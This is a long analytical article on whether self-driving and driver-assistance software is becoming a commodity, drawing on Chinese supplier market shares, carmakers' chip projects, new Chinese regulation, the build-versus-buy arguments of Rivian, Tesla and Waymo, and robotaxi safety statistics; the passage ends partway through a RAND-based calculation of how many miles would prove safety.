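Outside suppliers provided about 52 percent of the city systems in those nine months, and 57.9 percent in September. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute expects carmakers to eventually outsource almost all of this work. In Gasgoo's *Who Calls the Shots on Future Smart Driving?*, he mentions the cost and the risk of choosing the wrong method when nobody knows which kind of model will win.

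According to the article, a leading team of algorithm engineers costs more than 100 million yuan a year in wages. For a carmaker selling 300,000 equipped cars a year, that is about 330 yuan ($47) per car. Most of the cost must therefore come from collecting data, training models and testing.

Some carmakers spread the risk by using several suppliers. *2026年智驾平权之车企智驾方案梳理* (黄, 2026) lists seven outside sources of driving systems for Chery, counting a joint offer from Bosch and WeRide as one, in addition to Chery's own development team. Chery goes further than Mercedes or BMW because most of its suppliers provide the same general class of driver assistance in the same country. It can therefore choose whichever supplier makes the best offer for its next model.

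Great Wall Motor's experience shows why a second source is useful. In November 2025, Haomo.AI, a self-driving start-up that Great Wall had nurtured and that was once worth more than $1 billion, told its staff to stop coming to work. But Great Wall had invested $100 million in DeepRoute a year earlier, and local media reported that it had also hired Momenta for two models due to enter production in early 2026, according to China Services Info.

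XPeng, NIO and Li Auto, which all began as makers of electric or hybrid cars, develop their own driving systems. They regard the technology as part of their brands' identity and worry about depending on suppliers. "Leaving our fate in the hands of suppliers is terrifying," said NIO's vice president Wang Qiyan, as quoted in Changing Lanes' *NVIDIA Doesn’t Matter (for Driving Automation)* (2026). Xiaomi also develops its own software and came third in the nine-month ranking, which suggests that a carmaker can reach a respectable volume without selling its system to dozens of other carmakers.

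In *‘Existential Risk’: Western Car Companies Are Blowing The Software Race*, Hogan reports a survey by the consultancy AlixPartners, which found that 41 percent of Chinese carmakers get the components of their cars' wider software systems mainly in-house, compared with 25 percent of American carmakers and 27 percent of European ones. A dislike of writing software therefore doesn't explain why Chinese carmakers outsource driving software. Many seem to have decided that it is one of the parts they can buy.

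### BYD makes it standard

In February 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced that its God's Eye driver assistance would be standard on every model above 100,000 yuan and on most of its cheaper ones. It did not raise the prices of these cars, which included the Seagull, a small hatchback that started at 69,800 yuan, about $9,900.

BYD's God's Eye system has three versions. God's Eye C, which went into most of the cheaper cars, handled motorways and parking at launch. The more expensive B and A versions add lidar and can also drive in cities. So BYD had made motorway assistance free, but buyers who wanted city driving still had to choose a more expensive car.

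Geely and Chery announced plans to put driver assistance across their own ranges the following month. They must have started work on it earlier, because a driving system takes more than five weeks to develop. But BYD had made it much harder for other carmakers to charge extra for driver assistance. It included motorway assistance on a car costing 69,800 yuan, so a rival could hardly ask extra for it on one costing 120,000.

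BYD doesn't develop all of its driver-assistance technology itself, though it sells millions of cars a year and could justify doing all the work alone if any carmaker could. 黄 writes that BYD developed the C version of its system in-house but would keep working with outside suppliers on the algorithms for the B version, at least for a while. BYD also set up a joint venture with Momenta in 2021.

BYD has since started to compete on guarantees as well as equipment. In July 2025 it promised to cover accidents that happened during automatic parking. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), the share of owners using the feature rose from 21 to 93 percent. In May 2026 BYD offered a similar one-year guarantee for city driving with the A and B versions, provided the driver follows the rules for using them. A guarantee like this costs the carmaker much more if the software is bad,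 so customers can learn more from it than from a list of sensors. It also favours large carmakers, which can afford an unusually high number of claims.

### What do car buyers and carmakers pay?

City driver assistance is now available in much cheaper cars. At the Guangzhou motor show in November 2026, Nissan's Chinese joint venture launched the NX7 Ultra, with lidar and Momenta's software, at a limited-time price of 139,900 yuan (about $20,000). Deepal's L07, with a cheaper Huawei system called Xingchi, started at 149,900 yuan. According to Gasgoo's *The Next Battle for High-End Intelligent Driving Lies Below RMB 150,000* (2026), similar equipment would have been the main focus at the launch of a 200,000 to 300,000 yuan car two or three years earlier. DeepRoute's city driver assistance is already in cars priced below 100,000 yuan.

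Most people who buy cheap cars still don't get it. IT之家 gives these shares of new cars with city driver assistance in 2026:

| Price of car | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Above 200,000 yuan | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| 100,000–200,000 yuan | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Below 100,000 yuan | 0.04% | 3.6% |

In the middle group, outside suppliers accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the growth. This roughly fits the commodity argument, since carmakers that can't spread development costs over expensive cars would buy a system instead.

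None of these figures gives the price of the driving system itself. Carmakers usually include it in a trim level with other upgrades, such as a bigger battery or better seats, and a launch discount may reflect unsold cars more than cheap software. For example, Leapmotor's Lafa5 starts at 102,800 yuan, and a version with lidar costs less than 130,000. The lidar and everything that goes with it therefore add less than 27,200 yuan (about $3,900), and part of that difference may pay for other equipment.

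Suppliers' accounts give a better estimate of what carmakers pay. Momenta had revenue of 1.60 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta H1 Revenue 1.6 Billion, Up 76% YoY* (2026). If two-thirds of the 632,200 cars in the nine-month ranking were sold in that half, this comes to about 3,800 yuan, or $540, per car. The figure is very rough because the revenue probably includes engineering fees and other products, and because sales were growing, so fewer than two-thirds of the cars may have been sold in that half.

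Horizon shipped 2.218 million chips in the same six months, on total revenue of 2.055 billion yuan. 证券之星's *风口词典丨智驾平权* (2026) reports that it earned more from licences and services than from chips for the first time. Chips therefore brought in less than half the revenue, or under about 463 yuan ($66) each. This is close to the figure of just under $60 for Mobileye, although most of Horizon's chips, like Mobileye's, go into simpler systems. (Horizon supplies over half the chips for basic driver assistance in Chinese brands' cars.)

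The price of the cars has fallen and suppliers don't receive much per car, but Momenta's gross margin barely moved during a year of fierce price competition. The margin was 75 percent, excluding share-based pay. Revenue rose 76 percent from a year earlier, and gross profit rose 75 percent.

That result looks bad for the commodity argument, but gross margin leaves out research, the main cost of driving software. A software supplier could be in a ruinous price war and still report a gross margin of 75 percent. Momenta was still making a loss in early 2026 after adjustments, and it had lost more than 9 billion yuan in the three years before it listed, according to 钛媒体's *三年亏损超90亿元，Momenta需要更多安全感*. (Losses before a listing can include large accounting charges on investors' shares, so they may overstate the cash it spent.)

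Investors nevertheless valued Momenta at about HK$70 billion ($9 billion) on its first day of trading in July, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta's "Physical AI" Narrative, Supports 70 Billion HKD Market Capitalization* (2026). They presumably expect that revenue will outgrow research costs, or that enough competitors will fail, as Haomo did. In an ordinary commodity market, neither would keep a supplier very profitable for long, because new suppliers would enter. Entering this market would be harder, because a newcomer has to pay for years of research before it can match the leaders' prices.

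Carmakers and suppliers are using some of their investors' money to keep prices low for car buyers, but those low prices may not last if suppliers drop out.

### NIO's chip

NIO used to buy its driving computers from Nvidia, with four Orin chips in each car. In 2021 it began designing its own chip, which went into cars in March 2025. Changing Lanes reports that the project took more than 600 engineers and over $140 million. NIO's chief executive, William Li, told investors that the chip saves about 10,000 yuan, or $1,420, per car.

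The obvious calculation makes this look like a triumph:

$140 million ÷ $1,420 per car ≈ 99,000 cars

NIO delivered more than 300,000 cars in 2025 across its three brands. If all of those cars had the chip, it would pay for itself in about four months.

However, the $140 million may not include all the wages. Divided among 600 engineers over four years, it comes to about $58,000 per engineer per year, with nothing left for design tools, prototypes or safety certification. Some of the engineers probably joined late, but if all 600 worked the full four years and cost $100,000 a year each, on top of the $140 million, the total would be $380 million. NIO would then need to sell about 268,000 cars to recover it.

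The $1,420 saving is also relative to NIO's old bill for four Nvidia chips, not the cheapest alternative. Suppose NIO could have saved 6,000 of the 10,000 yuan by switching to another supplier or using fewer chips. Its own design would then save only 4,000 yuan ($568) per car. With costs of $380 million, the break-even point rises to about 669,000 cars, which is more than two years of sales, and by then NIO might need a new chip.

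NIO also spent money for four years before it saved any, and that delay adds to the chip's cost. But the calculation leaves out benefits that are hard to price. NIO can design the chip around its own software, no longer has to wait for Nvidia's next model, and could sell the chip to other firms. A carmaker with a credible chip of its own can also bargain harder for anything it still buys.

Changing Lanes treats the saving as a sign of how much profit Nvidia was making. Some of it was surely Nvidia's profit, but replacing four general-purpose chips with hardware designed for one company's cars would save money even if Nvidia sold at cost. The saving is also more than twice the rough estimate of what Momenta receives per car, which suggests that NIO had been buying unusually expensive hardware.

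XPeng has also designed a chip, which it says has about three times the processing capacity of an Orin. The same project would make little sense for a carmaker selling 50,000 equipped cars a year, because it would take two years to pay back even on the most favourable figures and more than thirteen on the least favourable. NIO's result also provides little evidence about whether carmakers should write their own driving software, because they can put a supplier's software on their own chip, or their own software on a chip from Horizon.

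### What changed after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 saloon crashed at high speed, killing three people. It had been in an assisted driving mode just before the collision, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025). Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) reports that orders for the SU7 fell 55 percent the next month, to around 36,000, although customers were also angry about the marketing of one version.

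In mid-April 2025, China's industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans 'smart, autonomous' driving terms from car ads* (2025). Carmakers also had to get approval before updating driver-assistance software in cars they had already sold, and they could no longer use customers to test unfinished versions. These rules slow the cycle of collecting driving data and using it to improve the software. They probably hurt the fastest-improving firm most, because its rivals have longer to catch up between updates.

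A mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems followed in 2026. It applies to newly approved models from 1 January 2027, and carmakers have until January 2028 to bring models already in production into line. 王 (2026), in *L2强标落地*, describes the main rules:

- Every system belongs to one of three classes: single-lane assistance, multi-lane assistance in which the driver starts each lane change, or navigation assistance. Labels such as "L2.9" are no longer allowed.
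- If the driver's hands leave the wheel for five seconds, the car gives a prompt, and then a stronger warning if the driver doesn't respond. It also monitors the driver's eyes. Repeated violations disable the system for at least 30 minutes.
- At 80 km/h, the car must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and slow down in time. At that speed it would reach the obstacle in 5.4 seconds.
- A recorder must store what the system and the car were doing.

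The recorder matters to carmakers as well as investigators. In January 2026 an Avatr 07 hit 15 vehicles in Nanning, and people online blamed its driver assistance. Ten days later the police found the driver fully at fault, and the car's data showed that the system had been off. Until then people blamed the carmaker's brand, and they might have done so no matter who supplied the software.

The standard keeps legal responsibility for driving with the human. But in September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance on crashes caused by both a driver's fault and a defect. The guidance preserves claims against manufacturers, provides remedies for misleading statements about what a system can do, and lets courts demand the recorded data, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). In a year-long campaign that began in August, inspectors are also checking whether carmakers have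 tested these functions properly and marketed them accurately.

Who gains from all this? 中财网's *智驾L2.9999“话术时代”终结，强制国标即将落地* (2026) expects the advantage to go to firms that have already invested heavily, and names Huawei and XPeng. One is a supplier and the other builds for itself, so the rules seem to favour size over either business model. The article expects small carmakers that buy "black box" systems, and can't check them properly, to struggle. (The standard's drafters included BYD, Tesla, NIO, XPeng and Huawei's car-technology company, so it isn't surprising that large firms can live with it.)

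The testing burden may also discourage carmakers from using many suppliers. Finet lists 46 track tests and a 72-hour road test in the 2025 draft, plus tests of what happens when something fails. A supplier can reuse some of its paperwork across customers, but a carmaker with seven suppliers must understand and document seven systems, and every change of supplier means more tests. So the rules make quality more uniform by setting a minimum, but they also make switching suppliers more expensive.

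### How far does the Chinese evidence reach?

All the systems in these figures need a driver to supervise them, and many drivers hardly use them. An executive at the carmaker Changan said that 20.9 percent of cars had city driver assistance but actual use was below 6.3 percent. In a Soochow Securities survey, 31 percent of owners said they used it often, and 20 percent said they were afraid to use it, Gasgoo reports.

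This weakens the evidence that the systems are interchangeable. If people buy city driver assistance because it is on the specification sheet and then leave it off, a carmaker can choose the cheapest supplier without anyone noticing the difference. People who used it every day might care a great deal which system they had. Huawei's share of the systems in cars priced above 350,000 yuan hints at this. It supplies more than half of them, and Gasgoo puts the activation rate in those cars as high as 98 percent. Those customers may be paying for better driving, or just for cars that Huawei helped to design and sell.

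Carmakers also can't get China's prices everywhere. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bars software with close links to China from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. It covers software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, and software that connects a car to outside networks. The ban on driving software doesn't directly cover Level 2, but an American carmaker would take a risk by choosing a Chinese supplier that couldn't provide Level 3 under the rule.

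In September 2025, China's government advised carmakers not to buy Nvidia's chips. Changing Lanes argues that this only hastened a change already under way, since NIO and XPeng had their own chips and Horizon was growing fast. Even so, a Chinese carmaker that prefers Nvidia now has a political reason to choose other chips, and Nvidia has less chance to learn whether it could win on price.

General Motors' Chinese joint venture sells a Buick with Momenta's software, while in the United States GM is writing its own software to run on Nvidia's computers. Momenta's low prices can't help GM much in U.S. negotiations if the other side knows that Momenta isn't allowed to bid for the eyes-off system GM plans to sell there.

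## Why do some firms build almost everything themselves?

Waymo, Tesla and Rivian could buy much of what they build. People who defend building usually rely on one of four arguments:

- Sensors, chips and software work better when one firm designs them together.
- A firm that controls its cars' data learns faster.
- A supplier can overcharge a customer that depends on it.
- A carmaker shouldn't buy the very thing its customers pay extra for.

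A firm can accept one of these and reject the rest, and they don't all support building the same parts.

### Designing the parts together

Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes the case for designing a car's cameras, computer and neural network together. The cameras determine how much data the computer must handle, the computer limits the size of the network, and the network determines which details the cameras need to capture. Engineers who can change only one of these must work within the limits set by the other two. Miller argues that a firm controlling all three will get a system that is faster, costs less and uses less power than anything that could be assembled from standard parts.

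Waymo, for example, went from 29 cameras on its fifth-generation car to 13 on its sixth, according to *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (Rubenfeld, Burch and colleagues, 2025). Waymo (2026) says sharper image sensors let it cover the car's surroundings with fewer cameras. Sharper images contain more data, though, so Waymo moved more of the processing onto its own chips. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo describes one that cleans up the raw camera, lidar and radar signals, for instance by removing noise from dark images, and begins combining them before the main computer takes over. Processing speed matters because a car doing 65 mph covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second.

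Rivian adds a point about timing. With its own chip, it says, it can start writing software almost a year earlier, Fortune (2025) reports.

As evidence, Miller says that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox never adopted Nvidia's in-car platform, even temporarily. He is wrong about Tesla and Zoox. Zoox's technology chief, Jesse Levinson, said the company had used Nvidia hardware "since the very start", including in the vehicle, according to Electronic Specifier's *NVIDIA and Zoox pave the way for autonomous ride-hailing*. Tesla put Nvidia computers in its cars from 2016 until its own chip was ready in 2019.

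Miller may be right about Waymo, but he overstates how much it makes itself. Waymo names Nvidia and AMD among its hardware partners and says it pairs its own technology with processors from outside. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* points out that the new chip prepares the sensor data and doesn't replace the bought processors around it. (Nvidia exaggerates in the other direction. Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* claims every major commercial robotaxi programme as a user, but a firm qualifies even if it only trains its software on Nvidia's computers.)

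| Firm | Processors in the vehicle | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its own chip for sensor data, plus bought processors | Bought from carmakers such as Zeekr |
| Tesla | Its own | Its own |
| Zoox | Nvidia's | Its own |
| Rivian | Nvidia's, with its own due in customers' cars in 2027 | Its own |
| Aurora | Nvidia's | Truck makers' |

Miller accepts Aurora as an exception. Aurora began running driverless lorries commercially in April 2025 and had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026. It wants to install the same system in lorries from several manufacturers, so it can't redesign each vehicle around its computer. Miller thinks Nvidia's hardware suits Aurora because Nvidia has already completed the slow process of getting the chips certified for safety.

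But Aurora and Zoox both drive without a human on Nvidia's processors, so joint design of the chip isn't essential. It may still make a system cheaper or better.

The best reply to Miller is that the leading firms had to build their own technology because nobody sold what they needed. Lidar cost about $75,000 a unit in the early 2010s, when Google's engineers were already working on what became Waymo. Tesla had its own chip about three years before Nvidia's Orin became common in cars. A newcomer today no longer has to design its own set of sensors. It can choose Nvidia's Hyperion design, which has 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and a backup if a computer fails. For comparison, Waymo's latest car has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, though these counts are weak evidence of how well each set works.

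This reply explains the early history better than it explains Waymo's new chip, which Waymo designed when it could have bought a complete computer. Saving money can hardly have been the immediate reason, since if the design cost $140 million, the minimum reported for NIO's chip, that would be $35,000 for each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo presumably expects a much larger fleet or thinks the chip makes its cars drive better. The chip is the best evidence that joint design is worth something even when good parts are for sale, although a company with a large hardware team may also keep building out of habit.

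### Learning from every car

Rivian's founder and chief executive, RJ Scaringe, puts more weight on data. In December 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe About Building a Car Company*, he argued that a firm needs to control everything from the camera to the software update.

Some suppliers sell a camera that outputs a list of objects but not the image itself. An end-to-end model would lose every detail that isn't on the list, so Scaringe wants the raw signals from every sensor. He also wants software in the car that detects interesting events, then saves and uploads the recordings, mostly over the owner's Wi-Fi.

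Rivian's first cars, launched in 2021, used a front camera from Mobileye and a rules-based design. Rivian's CEO, RJ Scaringe, says those cars can't improve much further and that their data has no value to the company. Rivian started again, and its second system, launched in mid-2024, shared no code or hardware with the first.

That second system runs on an Nvidia processor. Rivian got its data loop going with a bought chip, because what it needed was the raw recordings and the right to update the software. The argument is therefore a good reason to control those things, and a poor one for designing a processor. (Scaringe has other reasons for the chip, mainly lower cost and better use of its computing power.)

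Scaringe knows Rivian can't win by collecting the most miles. 雷 (2026) reports in *电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元* that Tesla has delivered more than ten million cars, while Rivian expects to deliver 65,000 to 70,000 in 2026. His answer is to put lidar and radar on every new R2, a mid-sized SUV. If the camera records a distant grey blur, the lidar can measure its shape and distance, and the network can learn from that measurement what such blurs are. Tesla uses only a few cars with these sensors for this purpose. Scaringe hopes that better-labelled data will let Rivian catch up without a fleet of millions.

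He expects fewer than five firms in the West to have everything this approach requires. Even if he is right, the technology could still become a commodity, as anti-lock brakes did. But some of those firms may not sell their systems. Tesla keeps its system for its own cars, and if another firm did the same, a carmaker might find only two sellers.

A supplier, however, can collect data from many brands at once. Momenta's city driver assistance went into about 70,000 new Chinese cars a month in the first nine months of 2026, as many as Rivian expects to deliver in the whole year. The supplier's advantage is smaller than it looks, because each model has its cameras in different places and some carmakers may refuse to share their recordings. Still, a small carmaker that builds its own system to collect data may end up with less of it than the supplier it turned down.

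More data doesn't guarantee a better system either. Rubenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that Tesla's cars provide 50 billion miles of driving a year to learn from. Waymo had completed 71 million driverless miles in total by March 2025, yet they judged Waymo clearly ahead at the time. They note that Tesla's recordings may be less useful than one would expect from the mileage, partly because a driver may take over either because the software made a mistake or to stop for coffee.

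Scaringe's own plans also support the reply. He wants Rivian to be a supplier as well as an integrated carmaker, selling its system to other carmakers. Those sales would spread the system's cost and, if the buyers agreed to share, bring in their data.

### What Rivian has shipped

In December 2025 Rivian announced the Autonomy+ package, at $2,500 or $49.99 a month. Rivian planned to follow it with point-to-point driving, eyes-off driving and "personal Level 4", according to Electrek (2025). The R2 would get Rivian's own chip and lidar from late 2026.

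A year later, Rivian sells hands-free driver assistance, but the driver still has to supervise, and the car changes lanes only when the driver signals. Point-to-point driving follows a navigation route and makes the turns. It goes first to invited customers who pay for Autonomy+, have a clean recent safety record and sign a non-disclosure agreement (Lambert, *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA*, 2026). Early access covers California and Florida, and a broad release is due in 2027. The R2 arrived in June 2026 without the lidar or the new chip. Employees are due to get cars with both in late 2026 and customers in 2027 (Lambert, *Rivian*, 2026).

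Scaringe's main idea, that a lidar on every car will train the cameras faster, therefore hasn't been tested in customers' cars yet. Meanwhile, Rivian is trying to get more out of the recordings it has. Owners who agree to share camera data send back more than 400,000 clips a day, most of them routine. Lambert (2026) reports in *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims* that in October Rivian bought Third Dimension, a 15-person British start-up, to turn recordings into 3D simulations. One founder had worked on simulation at Tesla and the other at Wayve, so the purchase also gives Rivian some of its rivals' experience.

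Cost is a more pressing problem. Scaringe says Rivian is spending "billions of dollars" on self-driving. If that means $2 billion, and Rivian sells 70,000 cars a year for five years, the cost is about $5,700 per car. Even if every buyer paid the full $2,500 for Autonomy+, Rivian would get back less than half. Rivian lost $907 million in the third quarter of 2026. It needs to sell far more cars, charge much more for the software, or sell the software to other carmakers.

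Volkswagen, the large carmaker that knows Rivian's technology best, would be the natural customer for its self-driving system, but has apparently decided to go elsewhere. Its deal with Rivian, worth up to $5.8 billion, covers the car's general software and electronics, not self-driving. In October Volkswagen also agreed to license parts of Rivian's voice assistant (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Is Licensing Rivian Assistant AI Tech to Volkswagen*). For driver assistance, press reports say it picked Wayve.

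### The price after you've signed

A carmaker may also build its own system because it fears what a supplier will charge later. Before signing, the carmaker can make suppliers compete on price. Afterwards, it has spent money that would be wasted if it left the supplier, so the supplier can demand more. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose two suppliers each offer driving software for $400 per car. The carmaker picks one and spends $100 million fitting the software to its new model and testing it. It plans to build 500,000 of these cars. Then the supplier asks for more. Switching would mean spending another $100 million, so the most the supplier can charge is

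rival's price + switching cost ÷ cars still to build = $400 + $100 million ÷ 500,000 = $600

At $590, the carmaker would grumble and pay. The overcharge would come to $95 million in total. (This leaves out the two years or so that switching takes, during which the supplier could charge even more.)

If there were no second supplier, the overcharge would be limited only by what the feature is worth to the carmaker. At $2,000 per car, it could reach $800 million. Spending $1 billion on an in-house system might then make sense, especially if the carmaker could also use it in later models, but it wouldn't make sense just to avoid losing $95 million. The strength of hold-up as a reason to build therefore depends mostly on whether a decent rival supplier exists.

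Rivian faced a hold-up as it prepared to launch its first cars during the pandemic, when some suppliers demanded twice the agreed price and threatened not to deliver. Scaringe recalls offering one and a half times the price, because Rivian had no leverage. Volkswagen, he says, is large enough to threaten to take its business elsewhere. The dispute wasn't over driving systems, but the same thing could happen with any part a carmaker can't quickly replace.

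Cruise had a related problem. Its cars ran on Nvidia's processors, according to Nvidia's early account of its robotaxi customers. Cruise's head of hardware, Carl Jenkins, later complained about the price: "There is no negotiation because we're tiny volume". He was describing a weak bargaining position from the start, which is slightly different from a price rise after signing. Cruise set up a 750-person hardware team and began developing four chips, but GM closed the business before they were finished. Low volume also makes it unaffordable for a small buyer to design its own chip instead.

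Designing a chip doesn't end dependence on suppliers, either. TSMC manufactures Rivian's chip, according to Bloomberg's *Rivian Tumbles After Unveiling AI Chip for Self-Driving Push* (2025), and the design uses technology from Arm. TSMC could also raise its prices, but it has many customers to satisfy, and Rivian at least no longer pays Nvidia's margin.

Keeping a second supplier is usually a cheaper defence. If the carmaker in the example had already connected the rival's software to another of its models, switching might cost $20 million instead of $100 million, and the highest price the first supplier could charge would fall from $600 to $440. That would save the carmaker up to $80 million, so it should pay no more than that to keep the rival ready.

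Volkswagen can do this with its cars' general software, because it has both Rivian and Xpeng. In late October 2026, *VW May Swap Rivian Software for China Stack in Europe* (Castillo, 2026) reported that Volkswagen might use the software it developed with Xpeng in most of its next Volkswagen, Skoda and Cupra models in Europe. Three days later, Volkswagen's finance chief said that the division between Western and Chinese software hadn't changed (Castillo, 2026, *Volkswagen SSP Will Run on Rivian Software Starting in 2029*). Volkswagen may never have meant the idea as a threat, but Rivian now knows that its largest customer has an alternative.

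A second supplier can't help with cars already on the road. Those cars run the first supplier's software and may need updates for ten years or more, so the contract should fix the price of those updates and say who provides them if the supplier goes bankrupt. It should also give the carmaker the raw recordings and the right to train another supplier's software on them. The two companies have to settle this before anyone chooses the cameras. Rivian got nothing useful from its first cars' data, even though it owned the cars.

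### Do people buy the car for the driving?

Miller and Reigl think a carmaker should never buy what makes its brand valuable, but their examples don't fit this rule well. They compare self-driving to power steering, anti-lock brakes and electric windows, which began as luxuries and became standard. They expect that by 2030 buyers of a six-figure Mercedes will demand a car that can drive itself, and that by 2040 buyers of a cheap compact will expect one too. If that happens, self-driving will no longer be a reason to pay extra for a Mercedes. Mercedes also developed anti-lock brakes with Bosch, and its reputation for safety did not obviously suffer when Bosch went on to supply them to rival carmakers.

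Scaringe's argument has a similar problem. He says that selling a car without self-driving will be like selling a house without electricity, but few people choose a house because of its electricity supplier.

Miller and Reigl could answer that people will pay for the best version of a feature even when every car has some version of it. Tesla is the best place to test this in the West because its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is probably the most capable one a private buyer can get there, though the driver must still watch the road. FSD now costs $99 a month in the United States, and owners can no longer buy it outright (Castillo, 2026, *Tesla FSD vs Rivian Autonomy+ Ahead of Autonomy & AI Day*).

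Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD customers at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier. The total includes outright buyers and monthly subscribers but not free trials, as 刘 (2026) explains in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*. The number of customers equals about 17 percent of all the cars Tesla has ever delivered. The share among people who could use FSD must be higher, because some of those cars have been scrapped and many are in countries that don't yet allow it. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that more than 75 percent of new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter came with FSD, up nearly 20 percentage points in three months.

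These figures show that many Tesla buyers will take the system, at least for a while. If all 1.74 million customers paid $99 a month, Tesla would collect about $2.1 billion a year. The real figure is lower because those who bought FSD outright no longer pay. Even $2.1 billion would be less than 2 percent of Tesla's revenue at its current rate, but more than two-thirds of its operating profit.

It is harder to tell whether people choose a Tesla because of FSD. Tesla says FSD increases demand, and its backlog of orders was the largest in four years. But it delivered 2 percent fewer cars than a year earlier, and the average price fell. The comparison is a little unfair because American buyers rushed to get an expiring tax credit in the summer of 2025. Tesla also offered cheap loans in the United States and cash discounts in China. Gross margin on cars, excluding emissions credits, rose from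 15.4 to 18.1 percent, and Tesla cited FSD subscriptions as one reason. FSD probably helps Tesla earn more from each customer, but there is less evidence that it attracts many customers who would otherwise have bought another car.

Tesla's other costs are rising faster. Its operating profit fell 56 percent from a year earlier as spending on AI and humanoid robots grew, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026).

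Rivian's pricing is a weaker clue. In December 2026 it is including Autonomy+ free with new R1 Quads, on top of an $8,000 discount (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Includes Free Autonomy+ on 2026 R1 Quad in December*). Rivian must think the offer will persuade some buyers, but a company that expected most of them to pay $2,500 for the software would be less willing to give it away. Switching it on in one more car also costs Rivian almost nothing.

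Even if buyers care who makes the self-driving system, it doesn't have to be the carmaker. Huawei's strength in expensive Chinese cars suggests that buyers may value a supplier's system. That should worry Mercedes more than if nobody cared who made the software, because customers might pay extra for better driving and credit the supplier.

### What should happen if these arguments are right?

If joint design matters as much as Miller thinks, systems that use standard processors should stay behind jointly designed ones, even as those processors improve. Someone who expects self-driving technology to become a commodity would say that the gap will close. Aurora plans to move to Nvidia's newer Thor chip in 2027. Miller says he would reconsider if Aurora then ran driverless freight at production scale and at a viable cost. He would also reconsider if a large Western carmaker dropped plans for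 its own chip and committed to buying Thor in volume.

If the data argument is right, small fleets will fall further behind large ones. Comparing Rivian with Tesla is a rough way to test this. In late 2024, Tesla's software could start from a parking space and park at the destination. Rivian's point-to-point driving won't do either at launch, so Rivian is at least two years behind on this feature. Tesla began releasing the latest version of FSD, v15, on 21 November 2026. If Rivian takes three or four years to match v15, the larger fleet probably does give Tesla a growing lead. If Rivian takes only one year, better sensors and shared methods matter more than the number of cars.

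If hold-up is a problem, carmakers that depend on one supplier should pay more when they renew their contracts than carmakers with two. In a commodity market, both would pay less than before. These prices are secret, so outsiders may have to watch what carmakers do instead. If several started in-house programmes just as their first contracts ran out, that would suggest hold-up.

The brand argument holds only if Tesla can keep charging $99 a month after cheaper cars include something equally good. The closest test is in China, where BYD includes motorway assistance for free and several suppliers sell city-driving systems. Tesla is still seeking broader approval for FSD there, so it hasn't been able to compete fully. But in October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that Chinese carmakers were strong competitors in self-driving and that Tesla had not yet established a real lead.

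## Does the last step to driverless operation keep rivals out?

Suppose a driver-assistance system needs its driver to step in once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives that far in a year would correct it once a year, and might reasonably tell friends that the car drives itself. In a robotaxi fleet that covers a million miles a day, the same software would get into trouble 100 times a day, with nobody at the wheel to help. (Waymo's fleet drove roughly half that distance each day in early 2026.)

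Most of those 100 events would be harmless, such as waiting too long behind a parked lorry. But if one in twenty injured somebody, the fleet would have five injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 in the areas where its robotaxis operate, and that the robotaxis have 0.67. A system that its owner almost never has to correct could therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary driver, and more than seven times as dangerous as a Waymo.

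The human also becomes a worse backup as the software improves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising tires drivers and that many trust the system too much.

A driverless car has no one at the wheel who can brake within a second or so when the software can't determine what to do. A remote worker can help a car that has already stopped, but a car doing 30 mph covers 13 metres every second, so it can't wait for advice about a child in the road. It has to detect the problem early, stop somewhere safe and connect to a worker who is free to help.

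On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos froze and jammed major junctions (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Waymo later said its cars had requested more confirmations than its staff could promptly give. An expert quoted in Fortune thought "operational management failure" was a more likely cause than a software flaw. In a supervised car, the driver would have looked at the junction and gone when it was clear.

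Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's Mcity transport centre, told Zipper that about 95 percent of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. If he is right, a firm can't reach driverless operation just by collecting recordings of rare events, such as mattresses falling off lorries.

### How many miles would prove it?

The standard answer comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They began with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a failure. If the chance of a death in any given mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, the fleet must drive until that chance falls to 5 percent:

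(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

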